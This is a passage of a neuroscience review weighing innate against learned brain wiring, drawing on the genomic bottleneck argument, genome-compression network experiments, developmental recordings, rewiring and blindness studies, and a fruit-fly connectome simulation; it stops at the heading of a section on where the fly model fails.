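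Innate and learned wiring can also contribute to the same ability. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Zador notes that a map made of these cells appears when rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest. Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2016) found in *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties* that from day 16, the age of first exploration, these cells form a new map in a new place and can bring back the map of a familiar place when some of its cues are missing. The tendency to make maps therefore seems to be innate, while the contents of each map are learned.

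Zador thinks face recognition is also partly innate and partly learned. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but monkeys still have to learn to recognise individuals. He suggests that the language areas of the human brain may similarly give children a scaffold for learning whichever language they hear, though his evidence for this is weaker.

### Why evolution leaves anything to learning

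The usefulness of innate abilities raises the question of why animals learn at all. Zador imagines two species. Species X is born with 98% of its adult performance, where performance means whatever helps an animal survive and breed. Species Y is born with 50% and takes a month to learn the rest. If their adults are equally capable, X will outcompete Y because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter.

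Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put a similar argument into a formula:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is how often it does the right thing, and α is how dangerous its mistakes are. If each step is a day and α is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, 94% of species X are alive after 30 days. If species Y's performance climbs steadily from 50% to 98% over the month, only about 45% of its young survive. In their own simulation, Shuvaev and colleagues found that within several dozen generations, individuals with high innate performance completely replaced those that had to learn everything.

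The conclusion depends on the two kinds of adult being equally good. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Where conditions change within a lifetime, a species that learns may produce better adults than one that does not. In the example above, the adults of species Y would need to raise about twice as many young to make up for the losses of the first month. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

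### The genomic bottleneck

The size of the genome limits how much wiring an animal can inherit as a list of connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds of nucleotide, so each can carry at most 2 bits, and the whole genome can carry at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.

Zador compares this with what a complete list of the brain's connections would take. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. To pick out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Recording a target for every synapse therefore takes 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Dividing this by the capacity of the genome gives

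3.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10⁵

so the list is about 600,000 times too long. This mismatch is the genomic bottleneck.

Zador describes the shortfall as at least six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million or more), but his own inputs give slightly less. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, later gave five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range, the factor would be about six million.

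No plausible correction to this figure would make the list fit in the genome. For example, most neurons might connect only to nearby cells. If every neuron connected only to cells among its nearest 100,000, each address would take 17 bits instead of 37, but the list would still be nearly 300,000 times too long. Other corrections would widen the gap, because the list leaves out the strengths of the connections and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body.

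By contrast, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome can hold up to 2 × 10⁸ bits.

| | *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | 7,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Bits needed to name one target | 9 | 37 |
| Bits needed to list every target | 6 × 10⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Largest possible content of the genome, in bits | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁹ |

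The worm's genome has room for about 3,000 copies of the list of its neural connections. Shuvaev and colleagues reach a similar result by allowing one bit for every possible pair of neurons, or 9 × 10⁴ bits in total. The wiring is also largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as one would expect if genes fixed it in detail. The human genome is about thirty times larger than the worm's, but the list of human connections is tens of billions of times longer.

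The calculation rules out one way of inheriting wiring, which is to store every connection separately. It does not show that only one part in 600,000 of a human brain's wiring is innate, because a genome could still determine all the connections by a rule if the wiring were regular enough. Otherwise, the remaining detail must come from chance events during development or from experience. The bottleneck does not show how much comes from each, so it does not support the idea that brains start out blank.

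Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of the human genome, so human ancestors could presumably have evolved a larger one if it had helped, though a genome 40 times larger would still be 15,000 times too small to list every connection in the brain. A small genome has room only for general wiring rules, which may be more likely to work in conditions that an animal's ancestors never faced.

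### How short rules build large circuits

The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. A slightly longer rule can limit each neuron's connections to neighbours of a different type. Rules can also match one kind of cell with another over long distances, because neurons carry molecules on their surfaces that growing axons can recognise. Using the same design repeatedly can shorten the genome's instructions further. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

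These rules explain how a small genome can produce a large brain, but not how it can produce a competent one. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules do not by themselves contain specialised knowledge, such as how to build a web. A spider's circuits have to differ from a grid in specific ways. The researchers therefore asked whether a short description could generate a network that can perform a particular task before any training.

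The model has two artificial networks, a large one that stands for the brain and does the task, and a smaller one that stands for the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely comparable to the set of molecules on a real cell's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons generates all the weights of the large network.

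To find a good small network, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated a cycle:

1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Use the small network to generate a new set of weights, and start again from those.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. After 500 cycles, a small network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, could generate a large network that scored 94% with no further training. An even smaller network, with 613 parameters, generated one that scored 79%. A network with random weights scores about 10%, since there are ten digits.

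The large network's untrained ability depended on the arrangement of its weights, not just their range of sizes. As a control, the researchers shuffled the generated weights, keeping the same values but changing their positions. Accuracy fell to chance, although the shuffled network performed exactly as many multiplications as before. It still learned much faster than a network with ordinary random weights, so the range of sizes seems to help with learning.

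The second task, CIFAR-10, uses small colour photographs of subjects such as aeroplanes, cats and cars. The large network for this task had nine layers and 1.4 million weights. At 92-fold compression, the "genome" gave it 76% accuracy before any training, compared with 89% after full ordinary training. When the researchers then trained this network, it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had already reached the same accuracy.

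The head start did not always carry over to other tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that compression would keep only the most general features of the wiring. But when they trained the digit-recognising network on pictures of clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspect that both sets of pictures are too simple to require general knowledge of images.

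Transfer from photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. Generated weights worked as well as a direct copy of the trained weights, though they came from a description 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version learned faster, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers tend to detect features that many images share, while the last ones depend more on the categories the network learned to tell apart.

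The experiment shows that a short description can be enough to specify a particular skill, which was in doubt from the work on simple wiring rules. It is weaker evidence about how real genomes specify skills, because step 2 puts what a network has learned straight back into its "genome", whereas animals do not pass on learned connections in their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and say they chose it for efficiency, expecting the overall effect to resemble that of natural selection.

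The amount of compression is also far from what a human brain would need. The best result was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, while a simulated running animal initially performed well at 4.9-fold. Larger networks may allow more compression, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each neuron's label. But the length of the labels only determines the minimum size of a "genome" that can tell the neurons apart, and nobody has shown that one so small could store a brain's abilities.

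Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a model closer to biology. Each neuron has a level of activity for each of several genes, and a table gives the effect of every pair of genes on a connection. If x is the gene activity of the sending neuron, y that of the receiving neuron and O the table, the strength of the connection is

w = Σₐ Σ_b xₐ Oₐ_b y_b

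For instance, suppose the sender expresses only gene 1 and the receiver expresses only gene 2, both at level 1. If the table gives 0.5 for that pair, the connection has a strength of 0.5. Training changes the weights only indirectly, by adjusting the gene levels and the table.

The basic model needed nine genes to match the 93% accuracy of a simple digit classifier, and it used 90% as many parameters as the classifier had weights. It needed far fewer parameters when gene activity depended on a neuron's position, as it often does in real tissue, with three numbers describing where each gene was active. With this change, a larger network scored above 80% using about 0.025% of the usual number of parameters.

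However, the researchers also tried a standard, non-biological mathematical method that builds the weights from random patterns, and it did about as well on the larger network. Much of the compression may therefore be possible because digits are easy to recognise. Results like these show that innate skills can fit into a small genome, but they are a poor guide to how small a genome could be for harder skills.

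Barabási and colleagues also selected wiring rules for how well the resulting network could learn. They trained the network in two brief rounds on one example each of five unfamiliar written characters, then had it classify new examples. With a tenth of the usual parameters, it scored 90.5%, slightly better than the 89.5% of an ordinary network prepared for the same test. The earlier experiment selected only for performance before training, which helps to explain why the learning rate did not change. A short set of rules can apparently prepare a network to learn, but only if the rules are selected for learning.

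### Organised activity before experience

Computer models can show what a genome might be able to do. Researchers have investigated what genes actually do by recording from brain tissue before experience has had much chance to shape it.

In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) studied grid cells in rat pups. In an adult, each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular lattice across the floor. Because the lattice repeats in two directions, going far enough in either one brings the combined activity of a group of grid cells back to where it began, as if it were moving over the surface of a doughnut, or torus. The researchers found this doughnut-shaped pattern on day 10 after birth, before the pups' eyes and ears had opened and before they could walk on four legs. The cells that track head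 direction showed a simpler, ring-shaped pattern by day 9. According to a seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the pups were asleep during these recordings, so the patterns were not a response to moving around at the time.

The cells did not yet form a usable map of the world. Their patterns gradually lined up with landmarks only after the pups began to explore, around day 15 or 16, and stable lattices appeared at about three weeks of age. Guardamagna and colleagues conclude that the internal structure forms first and experience then anchors it to the outside world.

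Day 10 is early, but pups have already had some experience by then. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* (2014) reports that pups turn towards their mother within three days of birth and that nearly all of them can orient towards the nest by day 8, probably by smell and sound. They also push their way in and out of a huddle of littermates, which the review suggests may be an important experience of movement and orientation. The same reservation applies to place cells, because a pup that leaves the nest for the first time has already moved around inside it for two weeks.

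Brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, avoid this problem because they have no eyes, ears or body. *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (Van der Molen, Spaeth et al., 2025) describes recordings from eight human organoids. The organoids produced bursts of activity lasting several hundred milliseconds, separated by quieter periods. On average, 28% of the cells fired at least twice in every burst. These "backbone" cells reached their peak firing rates in much the same order each time. When the researchers randomised the timing of spikes while preserving each cell's average rate and the rise and fall of the whole burst, this order disappeared.

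Van der Molen and colleagues found similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of young mouse cortex, but not in flat cultures, which they made by separating cells from mouse cortex and letting them reconnect in a dish. The flat cultures also had bursts, and their cells fired more often on average than those in the organoids. So cells with the same kind of genome produced different activity patterns depending on whether the tissue had developed in three dimensions. If wiring rules are in the genome, they seem to work only when the cells can grow in something like their normal arrangement.

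The experiment shows that human neural tissue can organise its own firing without any input from the senses. UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), the university's announcement of the findings, goes further and describes the instructions as being "for understanding the world". The recordings do not support that, because an organoid has nothing to understand and nobody has shown that its particular firing sequences would later help a brain to see or remember. The organoids were active for months, and that activity may have helped to shape their connections, but such wiring would still be innate because it would not depend on experience of the outside world.

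An experiment on zebrafish went further and blocked neural activity as well. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, studied how young fish turn to follow a moving pattern, a reflex that keeps them in place in a stream. Fish raised in total darkness made 95% of their turns in the correct direction, compared with 97% for normal fish. The researchers then raised other fish in tricaine, a drug that blocks spikes, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the test on day 6, which covered the period when most of the relevant circuits form.

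In the first hour after the researchers removed the drug, the fish turned correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They reached 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day, close to the 96% of normal fish. This improvement more likely came from the drug wearing off than from learning. The fish spent the recovery period in the dark, and images of their brains showed that cells preferred the correct direction of movement as soon as they responded to movement at all. Normal fish also took time to recover after only an hour in the drug.

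The treated fish swam less than half as often as normal ones, and some had hunched backs or uninflated swim bladders. The drug left other kinds of signalling intact, including the spontaneous release of small amounts of transmitter, which may help synapses to form. Barabási and colleagues therefore claim only that circuits like these can develop without spikes, and they expect experience to adjust the circuits later. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in the same species, the basic pattern of connections in the tectum, a major visual area, appears even without input from the eyes, but that visual experience alters its fine structure.

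## How much of a brain's wiring is learned?

Skills that arose recently, such as reading, are the best reason to think that learning supplies most of what an adult human can do. A zebrafish can follow a moving pattern without practice, but nobody is born able to read. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recent centuries most people never learned it, so evolution has had little opportunity to build circuits for reading. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, makes a similar point about quantum mechanics, which physicists have to learn because it is unlike anything that human ancestors had to deal with.

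Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, goes further and argues that the human ability to learn such things must rest on simple, general principles, because he cannot see how a complicated collection of special-purpose mechanisms could have invented quantum mechanics. This does not quite follow, since a new skill can use old circuits. Reading, for example, depends on recognising shapes and understanding language, which are both far older than writing. Zador quotes Moravec's view that deliberate reasoning is a thin veneer over sensory and motor knowledge that evolved over a billion years. Recent skills are therefore evidence that people learn a great deal, but they don't reveal how much of the underlying wiring comes from experience.

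### Learning from scratch

Byrnes's main hypothesis is about particular brain regions. He says a region "learns from scratch" if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random signals, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial network that starts with random weights fits this definition. So does the hippocampus as a store of memories, since an animal has nothing to recall before it has had any experiences.

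The definition allows for a lot of innate wiring. Genes can supply the learning rules, the large-scale connections between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns. The definition also excludes some wiring that experience changes. For example, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Byrnes regards this as an innate mechanism with an adjustable setting, like a counter in a computer program.

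He proposes that the cortex, the striatum (structures deep in the forebrain) and the cerebellum all learn from scratch. His "cortex" includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%, and he puts the total at more than 90%. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks are useful from birth.

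The 90% figure is a share of volume, so it does not mean that 90% of the brain's wiring is learned. A region could start out useless even if genetic rules determined most of its connections and experience adjusted only their strengths.

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that newborns do without learning it must come from the remaining tenth of the brain. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Some of Zador's examples of innate behaviour also fit this view. A mouse's brainstem contains a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to a second circuit that makes the mouse run away. The experiments on burrowing mice are harder to interpret because they do not show which brain region guides the digging.

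Byrnes admits that evidence from babies is hard to use. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning may happen in the womb. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

Byrnes gives more weight to an argument about granule cells, small neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of the brain's neurons. He thinks each granule cell connects largely at random to the signals nearby. His best evidence is that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar layer of cells. If the mixing is random, genes cannot specify what each combination means, so the cells that receive the combined signals have to learn it.

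One commenter on Byrnes's essay was willing to accept this for the cerebellum but not for the cortex. Neurons in an animal's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even if its eyelids have been shut all its life. The commenter also asked why evolution would leave every animal's cortex to discover edges afresh, when there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes.

Byrnes's possible answer is that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina may train the cortex before the eyes open. He would count the resulting wiring as learned. But it would not depend on experience of the outside world, so part of this disagreement is about what counts as learning.

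### Rerouting vision to the auditory cortex

A more direct test is to give a region of cortex the wrong input. In experiments on newborn ferrets, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, so that visual signals reached the primary auditory cortex. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that this region developed a two-dimensional map of the retina, although it normally holds a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, report that it also developed groups of cells that respond most to edges at the same angle, as visual cortex does. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, add that the connections running sideways through the region came to resemble those of visual cortex, even though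 the surgeons had not touched the cortex itself.

Sur and other colleagues also tested whether rewired ferrets experienced these signals as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design:

1. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain.
2. They trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side received a visual signal, and right when they heard a sound.
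3. They then showed the ferrets a light that only the rewired side could process.

The ferrets went left, as if they had seen a light. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost most of their ability to detect the light but could still detect sounds. Damage to the normal visual pathway made no significant difference. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

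With the same genes but different input, the auditory cortex can therefore develop different wiring and support a different sense. Makin and Krakauer accept the results but doubt that the region learned a new kind of computation. Visual and auditory cortex have a similar basic layout, in which cells amplify signals from the thalamus and inhibit their neighbours, so the auditory cortex may have applied its usual operations to an unusual signal. Nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout, could have done the same.

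This explanation fits Byrnes's view almost as well as it fits his critics', since he believes the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm. Zador also notes how similar the wiring of the two areas is, and suggests that a shared innate circuit may serve many purposes.

It is less clear how much of the new wiring came from what the ferrets saw. Visual cortex can develop a preference for edges without sight, so the order of the incoming fibres and spontaneous activity in the retina may have been enough to produce much of the same organisation in the auditory cortex.

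Experiments on kittens provide better evidence that visual experience matters. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for several months, starting just before it would normally have opened. Afterwards, most neurons in the visual cortex on the side opposite the closed eye responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the kitten saw very poorly with the eye that had been closed. Closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect.

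Makin and Krakauer point out that most of these neurons normally receive signals from both eyes, so experience only had to change the balance between existing inputs. They conclude that the cortex did not reorganise. But the change in balance is still a large change in wiring, because wiring includes the strengths of connections. Their argument that regions do not take on entirely new functions does not show that learning changes little.

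### Reading without sight

Braille combines a recent skill, reading, with an unusual input, touch. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the visual cortex of blind people responds to touch, sound, language and mathematics. In sighted readers, a region called the visual word form area responds to printed words. Several studies have found that it also responds to Braille in blind readers, although other researchers dispute what this means.

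Researchers have used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex and test whether it helps blind people read, since activity alone does not show that it does. In one experiment, pulses over the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille, compared with pulses into the air.

Makin and Krakauer are sceptical, because pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the region that handles touch in the reading hand. That would be odd if the visual cortex had simply taken over some of the work of touch. Later experiments found that such pulses also interfere with understanding what words mean, so they may affect language more than touch. Repeated pulses also affect areas beyond where researchers apply them.

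One of the two main explanations for what happens in blindness is that each region keeps its usual task but receives its information through a different sense. For example, an area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. People born without eyes also have some of the usual map-like organisation of visual cortex. If reading Braille uses the same word area as reading print, inherited connections may help determine where in the brain a person learns to read.

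The second explanation is that the cortex is flexible enough early in life to take on quite different tasks. Xiao and colleagues report that in people blind from birth, visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar, and that those with stronger responses do better at grammatical tasks. Their visual cortex also responds to the difficulty of mathematical problems. These responses are stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, as we would expect if early experience shaped them.

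Makin and Krakauer would call this reorganisation only if a region received a new input and performed a new computation that contributed to behaviour. Xiao and colleagues accept this as a reasonable strict test and do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. But they doubt that strengthening existing inputs is enough to explain why the responses depend on the task and its difficulty. Strengthened inputs seem sufficient to explain the responses to motion, while the responses to language and mathematics are better evidence for flexibility. A Braille reader has learned to read on either explanation, but it remains uncertain how closely the region's inherited connections limit the tasks it can learn.

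### What fills the gap left by the genome?

A list of the human brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. The detail that the genome does not specify can come from chance as well as from learning, and random detail takes just as many bits to write down as useful detail.

Suppose, for example, that each granule cell connects to 4 of the 20 nearest incoming fibres, chosen at random. There are 4,845 ways to choose them, so recording the choice takes about 12 bits. For 50 billion granule cells, the total is 6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 100 times the most that the genome can hold. Yet none of this information comes from experience, and much of it may make no difference to what the animal can do.

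Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, tried to separate chance from the effects of activity in networks of rat neurons grown in dishes. They used a fluorescent protein to measure the sizes of individual synapses every half hour for several days. Two synapses that connect the same pair of neurons receive nearly the same signals, so if activity controlled their size, they should grow and shrink together.

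In the first set of networks, changes in the size of two synapses from the same axon were only weakly correlated, at 0.17, compared with 0.06 for synapses from different axons. Over two days, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size. After further experiments, Dvorkin and Ziv estimated that about 40% of the change in size came from each synapse's particular history of activity, 10% from processes affecting the whole cell, and 50% from spontaneous processes within the synapse. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* similarly reports that synapses continued to change when researchers blocked the network's activity.

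The experiment shows that a synapse's strength can change a great deal without recording anything that has happened to the animal. It does not show that 40% of a brain's wiring is learned, because neurons in a dish have no outside world to learn about, and the figure applies to changes over a few days, not to all the wiring of an adult.

In *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*, Motta, Berning and colleagues (2019) mapped about 400,000 synapses in a tiny piece of cortex from a four-week-old mouse and looked for the traces that Hebbian strengthening should leave. They used the results to set an upper limit on the share of the circuit that such strengthening could have shaped. The true share may be lower, because other processes might leave similar traces, and the limit does not cover every kind of learning.

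The same map contains evidence of wiring rules. At least 58% of the inhibitory axons and 24% of the excitatory ones preferred particular kinds of target, such as cell bodies or certain types of dendrite, and simple models of random wiring did not fit the data. All three sources of detail therefore seem to matter, and subtracting the size of the genome from the length of the list does not give the learned share.

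### How much information does a brain learn?

Byrnes also made a rough estimate of how much information a human brain learns, based on a comparison with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

1. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to about 100 gigabytes without becoming much worse.
2. It knows perhaps 100 times as much as any one person about vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and the like, so a person's knowledge of such things might take 1 gigabyte.
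3. About 10% of the cortex mainly stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex might store 10 gigabytes, or about 10¹¹ bits.

As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 8 × 10¹⁰ bits. Byrnes suspects that even this rate is too high.

With 10¹⁴ synapses, the estimate comes to only 0.001 bits per synapse, although Bartol and colleagues found that a single synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because they perform calculations as well as store information. If a thousand different calculations use the same piece of information, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it. For example, a computer program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in an image, while each small patch of visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately.

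On these figures, a brain's learned information would be about 17 times the most that the genome can hold, but a full list of the brain's connections would be 37,000 times longer than the learned information. Most of the list would therefore have to consist of repetition, regular patterns and chance. Experience could still change more than a tiny fraction of synapses, since learning one simple fact might alter thousands of them. Byrnes's estimate is of the number of bits learned, not the number of synapses changed.

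Several commenters thought the estimate was too low. One objected that it assumes what it needs to prove, namely that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires. This is a fair criticism of the second step, which compares how many facts people and models know but may leave out much of what people understand about those facts.

Another objection is that a brain may need far more capacity to learn than it needs to store what it eventually knows. Large networks can often learn from less data than small ones, and people learn language from much less text than GPT-3 did. Jacob Cannell, whose criticisms Byrnes discusses, adds that compact storage tends to be slow or inefficient to use. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every word, while a brain can spread its knowledge over more synapses and use only a few of them at a time. These points may explain why the brain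 has so many synapses, but they do not show that the synapses contain more knowledge.

A third commenter mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. At a megabyte per book, that would take 9 gigabytes, nearly all of Byrnes's estimate. However, text compresses to a fraction of its size, and the story is an anecdote about one exceptional person.

In a later update, Byrnes said that using 100 gigabytes instead of 10 would make little difference to his wider argument. He also distinguished the beliefs a person uses from faint degrees of confidence in a vast number of ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong. Keeping track of all those ideas might take much more storage. The figure of 10¹¹ bits is therefore a guess at the size of a person's useful knowledge, and the brain may store more.

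### The innate scaffold

Zador replies to the case for learning partly by arguing that humans, with their long childhood, are a poor guide to other animals. This is a good objection to the view that animal behaviour is usually learned, but not to the claim that adult humans learn most of what they can do.

Zador's other reply is that learning needs something innate to build on. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method works well on every possible kind of data. A successful learner must therefore favour some patterns from the start, and he argues that evolution has selected for brains that readily learn what the animal needs to know. The convolutional network, an artificial example inspired by the visual system, is wired to detect the same small patterns in every part of an image.

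Byrnes accepts all this and uses the same example of a convolutional network, which has helpful wiring before training but random weights, so its answers are useless until it learns. The commenter who had defended innate edge detectors eventually agreed that a program could learn from scratch to work much as the cortex does, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts.

Byrnes complains that Zador discusses the brain as a whole, without asking whether the cortex and brainstem differ in how much they learn. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, another researcher welcomes Byrnes's division of the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". On this view, evolution gives an animal innate goals and training signals, which help the cortex learn what the animal needs. Members of a species could then reliably develop the same skill even though each had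 to learn it. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to recognise a good song but has to discover by trial and error how to sing one.

The two sides therefore agree about more than the words "innate" and "learned" suggest. Both think that genes provide wiring rules and learning mechanisms instead of a list of connections, that some behaviour works without learning, and that people have to learn particular faces, places and words. They disagree mainly about whether the cortex can do anything useful before it learns. Neither Byrnes nor Zador says what percentage of the brain's wiring is learned, and there may be no single correct figure, because experience and chance can both affect the present strength of a synapse that formed under a genetic rule.

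## Can a wiring diagram alone reproduce behaviour?

If an animal's abilities come mostly from its wiring, a computer model with the right wiring should behave like the animal, even if the model is crude in other ways. Researchers can now test this on the fruit fly, because they have a connectome, or map of the neurons and synapses, of its brain. The test works whether genes, chance or experience put each synapse where it is.

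Neuroscientists disagreed about how much a wiring diagram would explain long before they had one for the fly. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate in which Sebastian Seung argued that a connectome, or wiring diagram, could show how a brain perceives and remembers. J. Anthony Movshon replied that even someone who knew every connection would not understand how electrical signals turn into behaviour.

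### From a map to a running model

A connectome is essentially a very large table. Each row and each column stands for a neuron, and each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. Most entries are zero. To turn the table into a model that runs, researchers have to add at least four things:

1. **Dynamics.** They need equations for how a neuron's voltage changes and when it fires.
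2. **Sign.** A synapse count does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Researchers usually infer this from the neurotransmitter, which software can predict from microscope images, with some errors.
3. **Strength.** Ten synapses probably have more effect than five, but the map does not show how much effect one synapse has.
4. **Inputs and outputs.** Someone has to decide which neurons to stimulate and which neurons' activity counts as a response.

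Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made about the simplest choices they could. Their model contains 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult female fly, and every neuron follows the same equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the combined push from recent incoming spikes. The voltage responds over about T = 20 milliseconds, while the push fades over τ = 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g jumps by

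w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

with a plus sign if that neuron is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

For example, a spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to g. Because g decays faster than the voltage v can respond, v rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 needed for the neuron to fire. Two such spikes in quick succession would make it fire.

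Shiu and colleagues took the numbers in these equations from earlier work, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which was their one free parameter. The model leaves out electrical junctions, learning and the shapes of neurons. It also assumes that no neuron fires unless something stimulates it.

### The feeding reflex

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues started with this reflex because the mapped brain contains both the incoming taste neurons and the outgoing motor neurons. They made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at rates between 10 and 200 spikes per second and recorded which other neurons responded. At 200 spikes per second, 455 neurons responded, less than 0.4% of the total. They then activated or silenced responsive neurons one at a time to see how each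 change affected MN9.

MN9 responded strongly in every run when the sugar neurons fired 100 times per second. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same set of values, MN9 responded strongly in only 1 of 100 runs.

This contrast is partly due to tuning. The researchers had chosen the free parameter so that sugar neurons firing at this rate would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum, and a shuffled network might have needed a different value. The control also didn't hold the number of synaptic events fixed, because shuffling the weights changes which neurons fire. But without being tuned to do so, the model responded to sugar on one side by activating the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

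A broader test used 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region. The researchers activated each type in the model, then used light to activate the same type in living, genetically modified flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made the flies lift the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 types would have no effect, but 4 of them also made the flies lift it. The model was correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

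However, only 14 of the 106 types had any effect in real flies, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% if these 106 are excluded.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food with a little salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar. The same happened in living flies, where activating the neurons reduced proboscis extension to weak sugar water but did not prevent it with a stronger solution.

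The model also made a surprising prediction about the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress the cell. Counting only the direct synapses would have suggested that both groups activate it.

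### Where the fly model fails

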